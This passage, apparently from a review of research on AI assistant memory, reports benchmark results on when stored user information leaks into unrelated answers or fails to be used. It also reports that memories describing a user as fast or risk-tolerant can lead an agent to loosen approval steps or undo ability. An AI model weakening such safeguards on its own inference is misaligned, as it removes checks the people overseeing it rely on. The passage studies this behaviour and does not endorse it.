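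Most of the tests also score only what an assistant writes, but *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that memories can affect what agents do too. If a memory describes a user as fast or tolerant of risk, an agent may alter safety settings such as approval steps or the ability to undo a change.

Few of the tests measure the harm from sharing too little. Pulipaka and colleagues include 100 cases in which a good answer needs the stored information, alongside 200 in which information from another part of the user's life should stay out. Among models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.2 let irrelevant information in least often, in 4 percent of cases, but failed to use helpful information in 23 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 let irrelevant information in 18 percent of the time and failed to use helpful information in 2 percent of cases.

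They also tried passing on only the memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, the share of cases where irrelevant information got in fell from 50 percent to zero, but failures to use helpful information rose from 20 to 97 percent. If the two kinds of question were equally common, this filter would be worthwhile only if letting in irrelevant information were at least one and a half times as bad as failing to use helpful information. How bad each failure is depends on what the assistant gets wrong. Forgetting a nut allergy when suggesting a restaurant is far worse than mentioning someone's hobby for no reason, but each counts as one failure.
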